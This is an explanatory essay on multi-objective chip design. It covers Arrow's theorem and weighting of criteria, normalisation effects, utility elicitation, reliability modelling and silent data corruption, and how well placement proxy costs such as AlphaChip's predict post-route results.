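Their argument about orderly rankings has a gap. Majority voting by an odd number of criteria does give a consistent order if the rankings are *single-peaked*. This means that the designs can be placed on one line so that each criterion ranks one design highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. But criteria of the simple forms need not all fit the same line. Gaertner's counterexample has four options, a to d, in order of increasing power output. Weight ranks them a, b, c, d, power-to-weight ratio ranks them c, b, d, a, and cost ranks them d, a, b, c. Majority voting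 again produces a cycle, because a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, each on two of the three criteria.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument about moral values by the philosopher Susan Hurley. A person can change how they rank a given set of options, but a criterion can rank them in only one way, so a rule for weighing criteria need not handle other rankings. This is right for designs already measured. But engineers must write an optimiser's score before the search has found any designs, so the score has to handle whatever rankings turn up.

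Maarten Franssen disagreed with Scott and Antonsson in 2005. Jacobs and colleagues report that he argued that replacing voters with criteria does not remove the problem, because combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes and Arrow's conditions are reasonable for criteria if engineers interpret them properly.

Whether the theorem applies then depends mainly on whether engineers can compare a difference on one criterion with a difference on another. If they can, acceptable rules exist. Jacobs and colleagues collect proofs that without such comparisons, the impossibility remains even if engineers can measure how much designs differ on each criterion.

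The impossibility also disappears if every measure is a positive number on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Delay, power and area are such measures. A weighted product of them ranks designs the same way in any units, so a score like area × delay × power meets Arrow's conditions, applied to measurements instead of bare rankings. But a product with any other positive exponents also meets them, so meeting them does not show that the exponents are right. Halving a circuit's delay also does not necessarily double its worth, and Jacobs and colleagues doubt that a ratio scale is available for judging how good a design is, which is what a decision needs.

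They think full comparability is very rare in practice. For example, if a product needs a certain strength, no cost saving can make up for falling below it, so trade-offs are possible only within a limited range. Some people also refuse to trade safety for money at all.

Some of a chip's aims can be compared in money. A data-centre chip that draws one extra watt continuously for five years uses 43.8 kilowatt-hours more electricity. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs $4.38, which a team can compare with the cost of more silicon. A shorter battery life or a higher risk of failure is harder to price. Scott and Antonsson's reply is therefore convincing where such prices exist, but Franssen's answer is stronger where they don't.

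### How normalising can reverse a ranking

Some methods give up the independence condition instead. In a Borda count, a design earns points for its rank on each criterion, and the design with the most points wins. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) show in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* that a common way of comparing designs in pairs is equivalent to this count. They call the theoretical consequences of losing independence "devastating" but doubt that the practical consequences are as bad.

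In chip design the practical consequences can be serious, because a common way of putting measurements on one scale breaks the same condition. Min-max scaling gives the best value among the candidates a 0 and the worst a 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose that lower scores are better, both measures have equal weight, and the candidates are P = (1, 4) and Q = (3, 1). With only these two, each is best on one measure and worst on the other, so both average 0.5. The ranking then depends on which other design is present:

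| Added design | P, scaled | Q, scaled | P, average | Q, average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| (5, 4) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | Q |
| (3, 10) | (0, 0.33) | (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0.5 | P |

Both P and Q dominate each of the added designs, so nobody would choose either addition. Each still affects the result because it widens the range used to scale one of the measures. With (5, 4] present, the first measure ranges over 4 units and the second over 3, so equal weights make 4 units of the first worth 3 of the second. P's 2-unit advantage on the first measure is worth only 1.5 units of the second, where P is 3 units behind, so Q wins. With (3, 10) present, the same advantage is worth 9 units of the second, and P wins.

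An optimiser that rescales its scores whenever it finds a new extreme therefore changes the effective weights of the aims during the search. It may discard a design early that it would have kept later.

Fixed reference values prevent this reversal, but the choice of values can still decide the winner. If the team divides both measures by 2 and adds them, Q wins with the lower total, 2 against 2.5. If it divides the second measure by 4 instead, P wins with 1.5 against 1.75. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, normalising only moves the problem of comparing the measures from the combining rule to the choice of scale.

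They also give an example in which the rating scale changes the winner. Three concepts for a production process receive marks for yield, safety, controllability and revenue. With marks from 1 to 5, concept A beats concept B by 14 to 13. With marks from 1 to 3 that show only rank, B beats A by 9 to 8, because A's lead on safety shrinks from four points to two. Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a violation of independence, because a five-point ranking leaves room for two more concepts. But the five-point scale may also capture a real difference in safety that is lost in the ranks. Whether A should win depends on how much safer it is and how much that matters.

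### Asking for the exchange rates

*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) sets out a systematic method, known as multi-attribute utility theory, for obtaining exchange rates between aims from the person responsible for a decision. It begins with trade-off questions. Suppose a circuit has a delay of 1 nanosecond and draws 2 watts. An analyst asks for the highest power draw the person would accept to reduce the delay to 0.9 nanoseconds. If the answer is 2.3 watts, a reduction of a tenth of a nanosecond is worth 0.3 watts to that person from that starting point.

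The analyst then asks the same question about a design at 0.6 nanoseconds and 3 watts. Here the person might accept only 0.1 watts more to save another tenth of a nanosecond, perhaps because the software would hardly benefit. A weighted sum cannot represent both answers, because it trades watts for nanoseconds at the same rate everywhere. Van de Poel considers this constant rate the strongest assumption behind weighted sums and finds it implausible in general, for example when trading a car's safety against its cost.

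A more flexible form replaces each weight with a curve:

value = v₁(delay) + v₂(power) + v₃(area)

Each curve can flatten out where further improvement matters less. With three or more aims, this additive form requires *preferential independence*, meaning the exchange rate between any two aims does not depend on the level of the others. A chip can violate this condition because an extra watt may be harmless on a large die but overheat a small one, which makes the exchange rate between delay and power depend on area. The team can sometimes fix this by treating peak temperature as a separate aim.

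A team often has to choose a design before it knows the final measurements, so the analyst also has to ask about risk. Suppose one layout will certainly finish with 10 picoseconds of slack, while another has an equal chance of finishing with 60 or −20. The uncertain layout has the higher average, 20, but a 50% chance of missing the clock deadline. To measure how someone weighs such risks, the analyst asks them to compare a gamble with a certain outcome. If they are indifferent between a certain 3.2 watts and an equal chance of 2 or 4 watts, then 3.2 watts gets a utility halfway between those of 2 and 4 watts. The gamble averages only 3 watts, so this person will accept an extra 0.2 watts for certainty.

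Adding up utilities requires a stronger assumption than adding up values without risk. Consider two gambles:

- an equal chance of a chip that is fast and frugal or one that is slow and power-hungry
- an equal chance of a chip that is fast and power-hungry or one that is slow and frugal

The chance of a fast chip is the same in both, and so is the chance of a frugal one. An additive utility therefore gives the two gambles the same score. But a company whose customers buy only chips that are good on both measures would prefer the first gamble. Keeney and Raiffa allow for this with a product term:

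utility = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.3. If both are 0.7, the first gamble stays at 0.5 and the second rises to 0.7. Those values would suit a company that mainly wants to avoid a complete failure. This form still assumes that a person's attitude to gambles on one measure does not depend on the level of the other.

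The method assumes that one person has, or can form, a consistent overall preference, and it turns that preference into a formula. It does not derive the right weights from the criteria. With several people, it again matters whether their utilities can be compared. Keeney claimed in 2009 that Hazelrigg and Franssen had misinterpreted Arrow's theorem. Jacobs and colleagues found no misinterpretation, because Keeney calculates a group's utility from its members' utilities and so assumes that these are comparable, while Hazelrigg and Franssen do not.

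### Choosing before or after the search

A team that fixes the weights before the search must decide how much of one aim to trade for another in designs nobody has seen. This is difficult, but it lets the optimiser use all its computation on a single goal. Very large searches need some automatic score. Hazelrigg notes that just ten optional changes give 1,024 possible products, too many for people to rank, and that the practical solution is a numerical index that a computer can calculate.

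Choosing from a Pareto front afterwards means judging actual designs with known measurements. Many people find this easier, and their choices can express preferences that fixed weights cannot. In the earlier example, the designs were A = (1, 4), B = (2.6, 2.6) and C = (4, 1), with delay in nanoseconds and power in milliwatts. Someone who prefers B to A accepts 1.6 nanoseconds of extra delay to save 1.4 milliwatts. If they also prefer B to C, they refuse a further 1.4 nanoseconds to save 1.6 milliwatts, even though that trade saves more power per nanosecond. These choices are consistent if extra delay does more harm the slower the circuit already is.

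Choosing later takes more computing, because the search has to cover the whole front. It also gets harder as the number of aims grows, since an engineer can see a front for two aims as a curve, but nobody can visualize a front for six. In practice a program prepares a shortlist, and the rule for choosing it also includes preferences, such as AutoDMP's preference for short wires. A team can also search with provisional weights, look at the results and revise the weights before the next run.

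### Is one number enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated the same issue. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They treat reward as a scalar (a single number) and note that it can represent a weighted combination of objectives or an attitude to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2022) argued in reply that some aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards, and that relying on a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

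Suppose that a company wants one chip for both phones and data centres, and that A, B and C are the candidates. It scores them for phones as 0.2 × delay + 0.8 × power and for data centres as 0.8 × delay + 0.2 × power, with lower scores better:

| Design | Phone score | Data-centre score | Sum | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| C | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

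No weighted sum of delay and power ranks B first, although B is the only design that serves both markets tolerably. This is a fault of summing, because judging each design by the worse of its two scores (a Chebyshev rule) also gives a single number and ranks B first. A design program can calculate its reward once the chip is complete, so the reward can be any function of the final measurements. If the company knows what it wants, Silver and colleagues' position holds for this case.

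Vamplew and colleagues' position is stronger if the company doesn't yet know how to weigh the aims, or changes its mind. Suppose it starts with a plain sum and later learns that phones will make up 80 per cent of sales. Weighted by sales, A scores 3.04, B 2.6 and C 1.96, so C is now the best. A program that has stored only the old sums has equal scores for A and C and cannot work out the new ranking, but one that has stored delay and power separately can calculate it without measuring anything again.

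Separate measurements also show which users a trade-off harms. If a phone can supply this circuit with at most 3 milliwatts, A is useless in phones, yet its sum of 5.0 is as good as C's. The company can add the limit as a constraint, but only if someone has noticed the problem, which the data-centre score does not show.

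## How does reliability enter the objective?

A design program can calculate the delay, power and area of every candidate, at least approximately. Reliability is harder to score because failures are rare and often come late, some only after years of use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chip fails no more than once in 10 million hours of operation, a team would have to run 10,000 finished chips for about four months without a failure. During the design there are no finished chips. Whether a chip fails also depends on the temperature, the supply voltage and the software. The design program therefore relies on models of particular failure mechanisms, each of which calculates its own quantity.

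### Failure mechanisms and their measures

**Transistor ageing.** A voltage on a transistor's gate gradually traps charge in the insulating layer beneath it. This effect, called bias temperature instability, raises the transistor's threshold voltage, so it delivers less current and the circuit slows down. For constant stress, Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, a review of the field, give the formula

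threshold shift = B × V^Γ × exp(−Ea/kT) × tⁿ

Here B is a constant of the manufacturing process, V the gate voltage, Γ a measure of how strongly voltage speeds up the damage, Ea the activation energy, k Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and t the time under stress. The exponent n is about 0.17, so after one year the shift is already 68 per cent of its ten-year value.

The transistor partly recovers when the stress stops, so ageing depends on the workload. For a transistor under stress for a fraction α of the time, the formula includes a further factor of α^0.35. The threshold voltage of a transistor under stress for a tenth of the time shifts about 45 per cent as much as that of one under constant stress. Fast-moving charge carriers also damage transistors and raise the threshold voltage. In a third mechanism, defects build up in the insulating layer until they form a conducting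 path through it. The usual measure of this mechanism is the time to failure.

**Electromigration.** The metal atoms that current displaces leave gaps that can break the wire, and they pile up elsewhere, where they can touch a neighbouring wire. Black's equation estimates the mean time to failure (MTTF):

MTTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(Ea/kT)

J is the current density, the current per unit of the wire's cross-section, and A depends on the material and the cross-section. The symbols n and Ea have the same roles as before but different values. With n = 2, a 20 per cent rise in current density cuts the wire's expected life to about 69 per cent of its original value (1.2⁻²). Babu and colleagues give n for copper as between 1 and 2, and n = 1 would leave 83 per cent. Warming the wire from 105 to 115 °C has a larger effect, cutting its expected life to between 39 and 53 per cent for their range of activation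 energies, 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts.

Once the team has chosen a target life and a temperature, this equation gives a maximum current density. The router then only has to check that each wire is wide enough for its current.

**Supply-voltage drop.** The power grid has resistance, so a cell receives the supply voltage minus current × resistance. This loss is measured in millivolts, as an average or at the worst moment. By the delay formula that Gonzalez used, a 5 per cent drop from a 0.75-volt supply slows a gate by about 6 per cent if the threshold voltage is 0.3 volts and α is 1.3. According to *GIF* (2026), a paper on predicting voltage-drop maps, the drop often determines whether a layout meets its timing targets after routing. Engineers typically discover violations at that stage and then have to re-route wires, strengthen the grid or move cells, and each repair changes timing and congestion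 again.

A particle of radiation can cause a **soft error** by flipping a stored bit or sending a brief false pulse through the logic, without damaging the chip. The relevant quantity is the error rate, which depends on how often particles strike and on what happens after each strike. In an MIT lecture, Emer (2005) traces the possible outcomes of a strike. Flipping an unprotected bit matters only if the program reads the bit and the program's result depends on it. If the hardware can detect the flip but not correct it, the program may stop, but it doesn't continue with wrong data.

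Designers estimate the share of faults that cause harm by injecting faults into a simulated design. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) describes 100,000 injections into an open-source vector processor multiplying matrices. Among the faults with any visible effect, 86 per cent of the false pulses and 91 per cent of the bit flips led to wrong data. Silent errors were at least ten times rarer with 8-bit floating-point numbers than with wider formats. The same circuit's error rate can therefore vary widely with the number format that the software uses.

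### Adding up failure rates

Engineers usually express such rates in *failures in time* (FIT), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The chip that fails once in 10 million hours has a rate of 100 FIT, and an MTTF of one year corresponds to about 114,000 FIT. FIT is convenient for an optimiser because a chip's total rate is the sum of the rates of its parts, so the optimiser can update the total whenever it changes one block.

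The sum is valid if any one failure counts as a failure of the chip. To convert it into a single MTTF for the chip, engineers also assume that the parts fail independently and that each has a constant failure rate, so a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. A constant rate is reasonable for radiation but wrong for wear. If two wear mechanisms would each end a chip's life after ten years on average, with little variation between chips, treating them as constant rates gives about 11,400 FIT each and 22,800 together. That total implies an MTTF of five years, with 18 per cent of the chips failing in the first year. In reality, hardly any would fail in the first year, and most would last nearly ten years. An optimiser that minimised this total could use chip area to prevent early failures that would not have happened, while underestimating the failures around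 year ten.

### Corners and guardbands

For these reasons, reliability usually enters a chip's specification as constraints on quantities that the tools can calculate. Some of these constraints are checked at *corners*, which are combinations of process, voltage and temperature, such as slow transistors, a low supply voltage and a hot chip. The timing tool repeats its analysis at each corner, and the design must pass at all of them. This also helps to exclude designs that work only in the conditions in which the search tested them, such as a temperature-sensitive circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s.

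A *guardband* is an extra margin for ageing, variation and modelling error. Suppose the slowest path in a new chip takes 950 picoseconds and the clock period is 1,000, ignoring the short time a register needs to capture its input. If ageing slows the path by 6 per cent, it takes 1,007 picoseconds and the chip fails. To allow for this, the designer must limit the path to 943 picoseconds when new. If the path must also tolerate the 6 per cent slowdown from voltage drop, the limit falls to about 890, and the margins take up 11 per cent of the clock period.

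Providing this margin lowers performance or increases power or area. The team can run the chip at a lower clock speed, enlarge gates to make the paths faster, or raise the supply voltage. Raising the voltage by 5 per cent adds about 10 per cent to switching power at the same clock speed, and it does so from the chip's first day of use, before most of its ageing has occurred.

Some margins cover only differences between programs' results. Kahng, Lienig and colleagues (2022), in *VLSI Physical Design*, explain that the timing estimate inside a layout tool is less accurate than the final sign-off analysis, which is too slow to run repeatedly during optimisation. If the layout tool's estimate is too optimistic, the design fails sign-off and needs another round of repairs. If engineers add a margin to prevent this, the tool makes unnecessary changes that use extra area, power and time.

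A uniform guardband is also wasteful because paths age at different rates. Babu and colleagues report that spreading electrical stress more evenly over the routing circuits of programmable chips let them reduce timing guardbands by 14 to 32 per cent.

### How optimisation uses up spare slack

A design gains nothing by exceeding a constraint, so when a path has more slack than the guardband requires, an optimiser can replace some of the path's gates with smaller, slower ones to save area and power. It does this across the chip until few paths have spare slack.

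Suppose two layouts each have 1,000 paths, and every path must take at most 950 picoseconds. In the first layout, five paths take 950 and the rest are much faster. In the second, the optimiser has slowed every path to 950 to reduce area. Both layouts exactly meet the constraint, so they have the same WNS and TNS, but the second scores better because it is smaller.

But transistors age partly at random, even under the same stress. If each path at the limit has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ageing beyond its margin, the chance of at least one doing so is 0.5 per cent in the first layout and 63 per cent in the second. In real chips, the difference is smaller because neighbouring paths share temperature and voltage, so their ageing is correlated. The optimiser has still removed some protection that the objective didn't count, and optimisers tend to do this to qualities that an objective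 leaves out.

A team could instead set a limit on the probability that any path fails. This requires a statistical model of the whole chip, which can take a lot of computation. To address this problem, *SMART* (2026) analyses ageing and process variation together by combining machine learning with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with many random draws.

### Mean instructions to failure

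Some measures combine reliability with performance. Weaver and colleagues proposed a well-known one in 2004, *mean instructions to failure* (MITF):

MITF = instructions per second × mean time to failure

Suppose a processor completes 2 billion instructions per second and has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT. A redesign completes 3 billion per second but has a failure rate of 1,200 FIT. MITF rises by 25 per cent even though the new processor fails 20 per cent more often per hour.

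Whether this is an improvement depends on how people use the processor. The redesign is better for a calculation with a fixed number of instructions, because the calculation finishes sooner and is 20 per cent less likely to fail. A data centre with a fixed workload would need only two-thirds as many processors, so it would have 20 per cent fewer failures in total. But a controller in a car runs for as long as the car does, however fast the processor is, so it would fail 20 per cent more often.

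Like area × delay × power, MITF sets a fixed trade-off between aims. A 10 per cent gain in speed makes up for a 10 per cent higher failure rate, so an optimiser that maximises MITF can keep making the chip less reliable as long as speed grows faster than the failure rate. A team that uses MITF therefore still needs a limit on failures per hour if the chip has to run for a fixed time.

### Silent data corruption in the field

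Data from large computer fleets show that these models leave out some important failures. In *silent data corruption*, a chip calculates a wrong result without signaling an error. Meta (2025) notes that such errors can go unnoticed for long periods and that tracing them to a particular device takes extensive engineering. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), an early account from Google, describes processor cores that occasionally gave wrong results but otherwise seemed to work normally. It reports a few such cores per several thousand machines and attributes them to small manufacturing defects.

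Google has since published more precise figures. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations, though the platforms are hard to compare because they differ in testing and time in service. Mitra and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds.

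The median defective processor in their tests produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. If all the defective chips, one in 1,000, had this rate, the fleet would average 820 errors per billion chip-hours, even though the other 999 in 1,000 would never make such an error. A single FIT rate for a chip design does not show this difference between chips.

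*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance clusters that train language models. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices. Some GPUs made errors only in certain operations, number formats or ranges of input values. When the team replayed the workload that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Memory error counts, clock frequencies and temperature limits gave no warning.

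The two companies disagree about the cause. At ByteDance, testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to cumulative degradation instead of manufacturing defects, and the vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that had drifted under heavy use. Mitra and colleagues also see chips start to fail in service, but they attribute these failures to defects that worsen with use. They don't expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause, because the failures usually come much earlier.

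The timing of the ByteDance failures doesn't prove that normal ageing caused them, since a defect that worsens with use could also take a year to appear. Google's evidence is limited too, because it returned fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips for detailed analysis and did not choose them at random, and vendors could not reproduce a fault in 36 per cent of those. Whatever the cause, a guardband for the normal ageing of sound transistors may not cover a local fault, which can slow one path by much more than the margin. Spare slack can help with smaller faults. If a defect adds 30 picoseconds of delay, a path with 50 to spare still works, but a path that the optimiser has slowed to the limit may fail.

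Flipping one random bit is a poor model of such faults. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than three million simulator hours to inject permanent faults into the gates of a data-centre GPU. Single-bit flips made up less than 40 per cent of the bit-flip events. Only about 1 per cent of the silent corruptions produced infinities or invalid numbers, so a check for these values would miss nearly all the corruptions.

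### Reliability as part of the score

Some optimisers include reliability in their objective. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025) surveys floorplanners that consider voltage drop during their search. One quickly estimates the drop for each block and uses simulated annealing to minimise the peak and average drop. The advantage over a check after routing is that the program can compare block positions while the blocks are still easy to move. However, it is difficult to choose the weight for voltage drop. Once the drop is safely within its limit, reducing it further may be worth little, but an optimiser using a weighted sum would still lengthen wires to do so. A penalty that starts shortly before the limit would avoid most of this waste.

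Other methods change the circuit to reduce ageing. *OptGM* (2025) identifies connections between gates where ageing is likely to be severe, and merges the gates on either side into one larger gate with the same function. It also optimises the threshold for selecting which connections to treat. This improved its measure of circuit quality (PPC) by 12.8 per cent on average compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

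Babu and colleagues describe a synthesis method that sets stricter timing constraints for the paths that will age most and looser ones for the rest. It more than tripled the circuits' lifetime with little extra area. Another method, which isolates the paths most sensitive to ageing, saved up to 67.7 per cent of the area compared with conventional over-design. The lifetimes come from ageing models, so they are only as accurate as those models. According to the review, standard design tools still don't integrate ageing as fully as they do PPA.

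Machine learning can speed up the estimates, but its errors may be large compared with the delay that ageing adds. Babu and colleagues report a mean error of 3.75 per cent for one predictor of timing in aged circuits. On a 950-picosecond path, that error is about 36 picoseconds, while ageing that slows the path by 6 per cent adds 57. An optimiser that used such a predictor would need a margin for the prediction error as well as for ageing.

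If a team can estimate the cost of a failure, it can weigh reliability against power in money. Over five years of continuous use, an extra 100 FIT adds 0.00438 expected failures per chip. If each failure costs $10,000, that adds $43.80 per chip, the same as the electricity for ten extra watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a crash, the team can base the cost on lost computing time and repairs. The cost of silent corruption is much harder to estimate, because the wrong results may spread to other systems before anyone notices them. If the team has no credible estimate of the cost, it can still set a maximum failure rate and minimise power and area within it.

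## How well do quick stand-in measurements predict the finished chip?

A placer may compare thousands of layouts in one search, and computing post-route metrics for all of them would take too long. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) ran placements of ten circuits through an open-source design flow. Taking a placement through detailed routing took 3.7 hours on average, while computing its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) took less than 36 seconds. At those rates, evaluating 1,000 placements one after another would take about five months with routing and less than ten hours with HPWL. Placers therefore minimise proxy metrics such as HPWL, which helps only if layouts with better proxy values also turn out better after routing.

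### What the common proxies count

HPWL adds up the width and height of the box around each net's pins:

HPWL = sum over all nets of [(largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)]

A net with pins at (0, 0), (30, 10) and (10, 40) fits in a box 30 wide and 40 high, so its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is 70. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so no router can connect these pins with less wire. For two or three pins, a router can match this minimum if nothing is in the way. With more pins, HPWL can be lower than the shortest possible wiring. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 10 have an HPWL of 20, but connecting them takes at least 30. HPWL also ignores the detours that wires make around crowded regions.

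For timing, the larger problem is that total HPWL weights all nets equally. Suppose that moving a macro shortens 1,000 nets by 1 micrometre each and lengthens one net by 500 micrometres. Total HPWL falls by 500 micrometres, but the chip gets slower if the lengthened net is on the slowest path.

AlphaChip's objective adds two measures of crowding:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

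*Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, by the US research institute TILOS, explains the three terms. TILOS reconstructed them with help from Google engineers because the public code contained them only as a compiled program.

- **Wirelength** is the average HPWL of a connection, as a fraction of the layout's width plus height.
- **Density** comes from dividing the layout into grid cells and averaging how full the densest 10 per cent of them are. The program then halves this average to correct for the inflated size of its standard-cell clusters. This factor is separate from the weight of 0.5.
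- **Congestion** estimates how much of the routing capacity in each grid cell the wires and macros would use, horizontally and vertically. It averages the worst 5 per cent of these values.

TILOS found a density weight of 1 in the public code, but Google engineers said they used 0.5 internally. Cheng and colleagues followed the engineers' advice and used 0.5.

The wirelength term has little influence on the total. For a layout of the BlackParrot processor produced by simulated annealing in a 45-nanometre technology, the weighted terms are 0.054 for wirelength, 0.356 for density and 0.468 for congestion. A 10 per cent cut in density therefore improves the score more than six times as much as a 10 per cent cut in wirelength. None of the terms measures timing.

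### Proxy cost and post-route results

To test how well this score predicts the finished layout, Cheng and colleagues collected 30 AlphaChip placements of the Ariane processor, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and routed each one. They used ASAP7, an open academic model of a 7-nanometre technology. They then calculated the Kendall correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the proxy predicts the order of a pair no better than chance.

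| Post-route metric | Kendall correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| TNS | 0.09 | 55% |
| Cell area | 0.06 | 53% |
| WNS | 0.05 | 53% |

The proxy cost helped somewhat to predict wire length and power, but hardly helped to predict timing. With only 30 layouts, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction, so the true correlation with timing could be zero or modestly positive.

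Layouts from different placers differ more from each other, which ought to make them easier to rank. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology (NanGate45), the results were:

| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,487 |
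| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −205 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce (academic placer) | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −191 | −868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 |

The annealing layout had the best proxy cost but the worst TNS, and the human expert's layout had the reverse. The proxy cost puts 13 of the 15 pairs of layouts in the wrong order for TNS. The annealing and human layouts have the same wirelength term, 0.054, so the human's higher proxy cost comes entirely from density and congestion. Yet the commercial router finished both without rule violations, and the human's layout ended up with 10 per cent less routed wire.

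The ranking also depends on the weights. With a density weight of 1 instead of 0.5, the from-scratch AlphaChip layout would score slightly better than the commercial placer's (1.452 against 1.465), although its TNS is more than three times as large.

BlackParrot in GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre technology is a milder case. Annealing again had the best proxy cost. The human again had the worst proxy cost and the best TNS, but annealing came third of six on TNS, with about three times the human's total. The proxy cost puts 8 of the 15 pairs in the right order, about as many as random ordering would.

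### Variation between repeated runs

Some of this disagreement is noise. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane in ASAP7, three times with each of three random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices). The proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but TNS ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. Results varied even between runs with the same seed, and one seed gave −164, −228 and −355 nanoseconds.

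Annealing gives the same layout every time for a given seed, but across ten seeds its proxy cost ranged from 0.912 to 0.943 and its TNS from −37 to −141. Before placement, both methods group the standard cells into clusters. When Cheng and colleagues varied only the seed for that step, WNS was about −100 picoseconds in four cases and −398 in the fifth.

A comparison of single runs can therefore mislead. In the main results for Ariane in ASAP7, pre-trained AlphaChip beat annealing on TNS, −105 against −141. But that annealing run had the worst TNS of the ten seeds, whose average was −94. The variation among pre-trained AlphaChip runs is unknown, because the repeated AlphaChip runs all started from scratch.

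The proxy cost was also a better predictor in the repeated runs than in the 30 placements. Across the nine AlphaChip runs, it ranked 31 of 36 pairs correctly by TNS, and the run with the lowest cost had the best TNS. Across the ten annealing runs, it ranked 29 of 45 pairs correctly, but the run with the lowest cost had only an average TNS. All three sets are layouts of the same circuit in the same technology, so the correlation of 0.09 is a rough estimate and not a fixed property of the proxy.

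Published values of a proxy can be unreliable too. In a conference talk, Madden (2026) pointed out that a 2023 paper reports a result of 1.67 for the placer ChiPFormer, while a 2025 paper reports 3.35 (lower is better). The confirmed result for RePlAce, another placer, was around 2.15, so ChiPFormer was either clearly better or much worse than RePlAce, depending on which figure is used.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

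The 2021 *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaChip reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to human ones in power, performance and area. Cheng and colleagues disagreed in a first assessment published in 2023. According to *Communications of the ACM*, they found that human experts and annealing produced better layouts in most of their tests.

Three of AlphaChip's developers replied the following year. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, argued that the 2023 study had not run their method as described:

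- It had not pre-trained the system on other circuits. In the *Nature* paper's test on Ariane, an untrained system needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6.
- It had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
- It had stopped training too early on at least four of the six test cases.
- It had tested older 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google's chips used 7 nanometres or less. Below 10 nanometres, factories often print one layer in several passes, so congestion becomes a problem at lower densities. The density and congestion terms might therefore need adjusting for older technologies.

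The 2025 re-test addressed each of these objections. Cheng and colleagues started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks of its AI processors and released in 2024. They used 256 collection processes and up to twice the suggested number of training iterations, and they repeated runs that failed to converge. They kept eight graphics processors because AlphaChip's developers had recommended that number in a 2022 paper. They also added two 7-nanometre tests, ASAP7 and Google's public version of Ariane.

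Across the nine main test cases, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and AlphaChip in three. An error in the training setup is unlikely to explain the results, because pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on Google's Ariane, better than Google's published 0.787. Annealing reached 0.750 on the same design. On BlackParrot in 45 nanometres, pre-trained AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing. On the two larger designs, human experts had better post-route results than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

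The re-test gave mixed results for pre-training. On Ariane in three technologies, systems trained from scratch reached good layouts about as quickly as pre-trained ones, contrary to Google's experience. But on an enlarged version of Google's Ariane with 532 macros, only the pre-trained systems converged. Pre-training may also help Google more than it helped in these tests. AlphaChip is pre-trained on blocks from earlier generations of Google's processors before it lays out current blocks, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. BlackParrot probably resembles those earlier blocks less than a new Google processor does.

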